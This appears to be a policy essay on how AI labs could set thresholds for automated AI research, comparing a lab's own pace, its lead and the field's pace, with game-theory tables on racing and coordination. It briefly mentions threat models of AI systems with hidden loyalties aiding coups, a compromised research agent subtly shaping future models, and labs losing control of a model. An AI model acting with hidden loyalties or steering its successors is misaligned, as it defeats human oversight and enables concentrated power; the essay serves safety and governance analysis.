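METR measured one company's pace. A developer could base its AI R&D threshold on that measure, on its lead over the next developer, or on the pace of the whole field. Each measure relates to a different harm, so the choice depends on which harm the threshold should prevent.

### The harm that each measure tracks

A lab's pace matters most for its own oversight. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards.

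Suppose a lab's safety team needs four months to check a new model thoroughly. If a model arrives every six months, the team finishes each check with two months to spare. If one arrives every three months, the team falls another month behind with each model. It finishes checking the fourth model seven months after that model arrived, and by then the lab has two newer ones.

The backlog is the same whether or not a rival would soon have found the same techniques, but it depends on how fast the team checks them. If AI cuts each check to two months, the backlog disappears. So a faster pace is only a sign that oversight may be falling behind, and the lab has to compare that pace with the speed of its own safety work.

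A lead matters for the concentration of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, whose jobs AI could do. They worry about AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities.

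Of the ways AI could enable a coup, only exclusive access to models depends on a lead over rivals. If three companies offer similar models, the courts, officials and opponents who might resist a coup can use them too. But a president could replace soldiers with loyal machines even if other countries had equally good ones, so a threshold based on a lead would cover only part of the danger.

A lead also gives a lab time to be cautious. If its nearest rival needs eight months to catch up, the lab can spend up to eight months on safety work without falling behind. But the same lead makes the concentration of power more likely. In his November essay, Amodei says he thinks the leading company has the most influence over other companies' safety practices, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

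The field's pace determines how much time everyone else has to adapt. In a paper for RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that new capabilities could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them. If legislators need two years to write and pass a law, models gain 30 ECI points in that time at 15 points a year, and 60 at double that pace. It hardly matters to them which company made the gains.

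But people mostly adapt to models they can see and use. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give the public more time before it had to deal with each new ability, but it would give the labs' safety teams no extra time and would widen the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else has.

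### Four test cases

Suppose two leading labs score 150 and 145 on the ECI, a third scores 130, and all three gain 15 points a year. A pace threshold, whether it tracks one lab or the best model in the field, triggers at a gain of 30 points a year. A lead threshold triggers when the leading lab is six months ahead, measured by how long ago it passed the next lab's current score. The table shows which thresholds would trigger after a year of each change.

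| What changes | A lab's own pace | A lab's lead | The field's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab doubles its pace | Yes, at all three | No, it falls from 4 months to 2 | Yes |
| The leader doubles its pace in secret | Yes, at that lab | Yes, at 8 months, if private models count | Only if private models count |
| The third lab doubles its pace by rediscovering what the leaders know | Yes, at that lab | No | No |
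| AI cancels a slowdown, so the pace stays at 15 | No | No | No |

The leader's lead is most misleading when every lab speeds up together. It shrinks, which makes the situation look safer, even though all three safety teams and the rest of society have half as much time as before.

In the secret case, if the leader has started keeping each model private for six months, outsiders still see the usual gain of 15 points. Only people with access to the private models can tell that anything has changed, so a threshold based on the lab's own pace works only if the lab applies it honestly.

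This case is plausible. Inc. Russia reports that the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November about a similar problem. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments risk learning late what AI can do.

When the third lab catches up, its own threshold triggers although the field has learned nothing new. The lab still has reason for concern because its models are improving twice as fast as its safety team is used to, even if the team can borrow tests and safeguards that the leaders have published. The catch-up also matters to the other labs. The leader is still four months ahead of the next lab, but a slowdown now needs the agreement of three labs near the frontier instead of two.

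In the last case, no threshold triggers, because nobody has less time than before. Anthropic deliberately excluded this case from its own threshold, which seems reasonable if the worry is how fast AI progresses.

However, some dangers depend on how much of the research AI does, regardless of pace. The AI Security Institute points out that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. Sarma and colleagues add that someone who compromised a research agent inside a lab could subtly influence future systems. A threshold based on pace, whether one developer's or the whole field's, therefore needs a separate threshold for automation alongside it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have.

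### Arguments for using the lab's own pace

A lab can measure its own work and change it. It has scores for its unreleased models, records of what its AI agents did and the power to hold a model back. It would have to guess most of its rivals' scores and records. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

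Some earlier proposals also address individual developers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at which 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and government agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations. The recommendations set out what a frontier developer should do before it reaches the thresholds.

A field-wide test also makes it easy for each developer to deny responsibility. Suppose ten equal labs share their techniques and AI doubles the speed of every lab's search, so the field finds techniques twice as fast as before. Any one lab can correctly say that without its own AI, the field would still be 1.9 times as fast as before, so its AI has raised the pace by only about 5%. If each lab promised to act when its own AI doubled the field's pace, none would have to act, even though the pace had doubled.

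The labs could instead promise to act whenever the field's pace doubled, whatever the cause. They would then all reach the threshold at the same time, but a lab that hadn't sped up would have to take the same precautions as the one that had caused the acceleration. Each lab would also have to rely on figures it couldn't check.

The main objection to using a lab's own pace is that the lab judges itself. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

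Access to the evidence doesn't always settle the question either. In its post announcing *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model had clearly come close to a threshold but nobody could be sure it had passed. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't resolve this, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

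Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest, and they need access to only one company at a time. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

### Arguments for using the field's pace

The total danger depends on what every developer does, so a developer that stops alone may reduce it only a little. If the leader stops, a rival four months behind reaches the same level four months later, provided it wasn't relying on the leader's techniques. Society gains four months, and the field then advances at the rival's pace.

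This is the collective action problem behind Anthropic's rewritten policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company also believes that it would be unable to do safety research if it fell behind. It adds that some safeguards may be impossible for one developer alone, citing a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable governments' hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

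How much one lab can achieve alone depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants to use AI for a cyberattack can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. One lab's safeguards therefore prevent few attacks if a rival offers an equally capable model without them.

With accidents, each lab adds to the total risk. Suppose two labs each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model this year. The chance that at least one loses control is 9.75%. If one lab cuts its risk to 1% and the other changes nothing, that chance falls to 5.95%. So a lab can't excuse weak oversight of its own models by pointing out that a rival's are just as capable.

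Anthropic could reply that the careful lab might fall behind while it does this work, leaving the careless one to build the most powerful models. That risk depends on how long the work takes and how big the lead is. If the safety work takes a few weeks and the next lab is four months behind, the risk is a weak reason to skip it.

### "If we stop, others will continue"

Philosophers discussed this argument long before AI companies used it. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly, so it seems that refusing would only make things worse.

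An AI company that makes the same argument assumes that its rivals will build an equally dangerous model whatever it does. If they will, stopping would make the world little safer and the company would lose customers, staff and influence, which is a good reason not to stop alone. But every company can make this argument, and if they all act on it, the result may be bad for all of them.

Suppose labs A and B must each decide whether to go ahead with a risky model or wait for better safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both go ahead, 9% if only one does and 2% if both wait. A lab that waits alone loses customers, which its managers consider as bad as another 3 percentage points of risk. If both wait, each lab's business loss is equivalent to only 1 point. The table adds lab A's business loss to the risk of catastrophe, so lower numbers are better. The last column also assumes that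 a lab that goes ahead alone wins most of the market, which its managers value at 7 points.

| | B goes ahead | B waits | B waits, and going ahead alone wins the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| A waits | 12 | 3 | 3 |

If A expects B to go ahead, A does better by going ahead too, because waiting would reduce the risk by only one point and lose A three. B's managers reason the same way about A. Both labs end up at 10, when they could both have been at 3. Each is right that its own restraint would achieve little given what the other is doing, but each goes ahead only because it expects the other to.

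Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, A and B can't each escape blame by pointing to the other. But this doesn't settle what A should do if B will go ahead regardless, in which case stopping alone may achieve nothing.

The argument is weaker if a company's choice changes what its rivals do, and some evidence suggests that it can. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

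These steps required much less sacrifice than a long delay would, so they don't show that a rival would match such a delay. Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, as Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

A company can influence its rivals for the worse too. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race, and that it could promote good safety practices from second place. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's weaker commitments as an excuse to weaken theirs. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, but a company that assumes they are zero has an incomplete estimate of its own impact.

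Williams and Freund point out another problem with letting a company continue whenever it adds little risk to what others already pose. Such a rule gives the company an incentive to argue that its contribution is small even when it isn't. They still prefer Anthropic's new policy, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

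### Whether coordination would solve the problem

In the middle column of the table, A prefers to wait if B does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Each lab needs good evidence that the other is waiting, which outside evaluators or shared records could provide. The labs don't need to force each other to wait.

If going ahead alone wins the market, as in the last column, A does better by going ahead even if it is certain that B will wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so evidence that B will wait isn't enough to make A wait. That requires a penalty for going ahead. In this example, a penalty worth more than 2 points would make waiting the better choice whatever the other lab did.

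Frontier developers may be closer to this second situation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share sale, so the rewards for staying ahead could be very large. But a catastrophe would also hurt the company that won the market, and the managers' choice depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

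In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic adopted one of the plan's three parts, outside evaluators, by itself. The other two require coordination, first among democratic countries and their companies and then with China. Amodei considered regulation the most effective method because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

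Many people who work at AI companies seem to agree that one company can't solve the problem. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that the number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support work on ways to pace progress across the frontier. They do not call for an immediate slowdown.

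*OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to keep building more capable systems under stronger oversight and to coordinate a slowdown when necessary. He thinks the companies' own frameworks may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, perhaps with outside auditors. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, goes further in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance to slow down further when it matters most.

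They all want at least part of the response to apply to every leading developer, which requires some measure of what the whole field is doing. None of them disputes that developers should also watch their own models.

Critics object to leaving this to the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new competitors and create a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

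The objection about competition has some force even if the companies are sincere, because an agreement between the three leading labs could slow them all while keeping everyone else behind. Society would have more time, but power would remain concentrated in the same few companies.

Coordination also fails if an important developer doesn't take part. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. If every American lab stopped, Chinese labs would take about that long to catch up, or longer if they had been learning from American models. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies, and doubts that China would advance AI much further by itself.

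Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his objection to pausing is mainly that others would continue, a problem that coordination could address. If he would not, he must think that the benefits of AI, or his confidence that developers can build it safely, justifies continuing.

Governments have so far been less receptive than companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's September proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

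Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, considers how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on how a company has set up its research would follow the individual developer, and it could trigger even if nobody's pace had changed. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

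### Combining the measures

A lab could combine the measures by letting its own pace trigger its threshold and using information about the field to choose the response. As soon as its pace had doubled, the lab would tighten security, watch its research agents more closely and give its safety team time to catch up, all of which help whatever its rivals are doing.

The lab would then compare itself with the field. If every lab had sped up, governments would need to know, because society would have less time. If the lab had pulled far ahead, it could delay longer, and it would need outside checks on who could use its best models and for what. If it was catching up, it could adopt the leaders' safeguards instead of designing its own.

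This arrangement lets the lab return to the argument about rivals at the second stage, when it decides how long to delay. To limit the damage, the lab could look at the information about rivals only after announcing that it had met the threshold. That would at least stop it from using a rival's progress to deny its own speed-up.

But an announcement may not achieve much by itself. Anthropic hoped that when it reached a threshold, its evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It later concluded that this had mostly not happened, partly because its results were too uncertain to make a strong case.

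A law could go further and require every leading developer to respond when any one of them met the threshold. Then a lab would not fall behind its rivals by honestly reporting that it had met the threshold. But in the third test case, a lab that was only catching up would force every leading developer to respond, so meeting the threshold would also have to require a pace well above the field's previous fastest. A trailing lab might even be glad to meet the threshold if that slowed the leaders.

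In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose specifying in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, policy would rely more on incentives than on delay, encouraging them to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal includes better ways for parties that don't trust each other to verify an agreement. Fist and colleagues also want any policy to avoid putting cautious labs at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies, and they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs.

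All these designs would work better with reliable figures for the whole field. Each developer could regularly give the same outside body its best internal score, the date it reached that score and an account of how it used AI in research. That body could then include private models when calculating the field's pace and each lab's lead, which would let it detect the second test case. Unlike sealed records of individual techniques, these reports wouldn't need to reveal how any model worked.

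A threshold for the whole field would require developers to report comparable figures, which they currently do not. According to Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute's letter drew on data from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported the share of its research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, while OpenAI reported that its average researcher managed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day. Nobody can combine these two figures or use them to tell which company had automated more.

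Even summary figures can reveal confidential information about individual labs. If the outside body announced that three labs were gaining an average of 25 points a year, a lab gaining 20 would know that the other two averaged 27.5. With only two labs, each could work out the other's pace exactly. The body could instead announce only whether the field had passed a threshold, but outsiders would then have little evidence to check its judgement against.

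Its independence would matter a great deal, and critics already question whether existing evaluators are independent. The American Conservative alleges that METR has funding and personal ties to people at Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A public body would avoid such ties, but companies might be less willing to trust a government with their figures.

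The outside body would also have to decide whom to tell if one lab had secretly doubled its pace. Telling its rivals might make them race harder. Telling only a government would avoid that, but Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among those who might use exclusive access to advanced AI to seize power.
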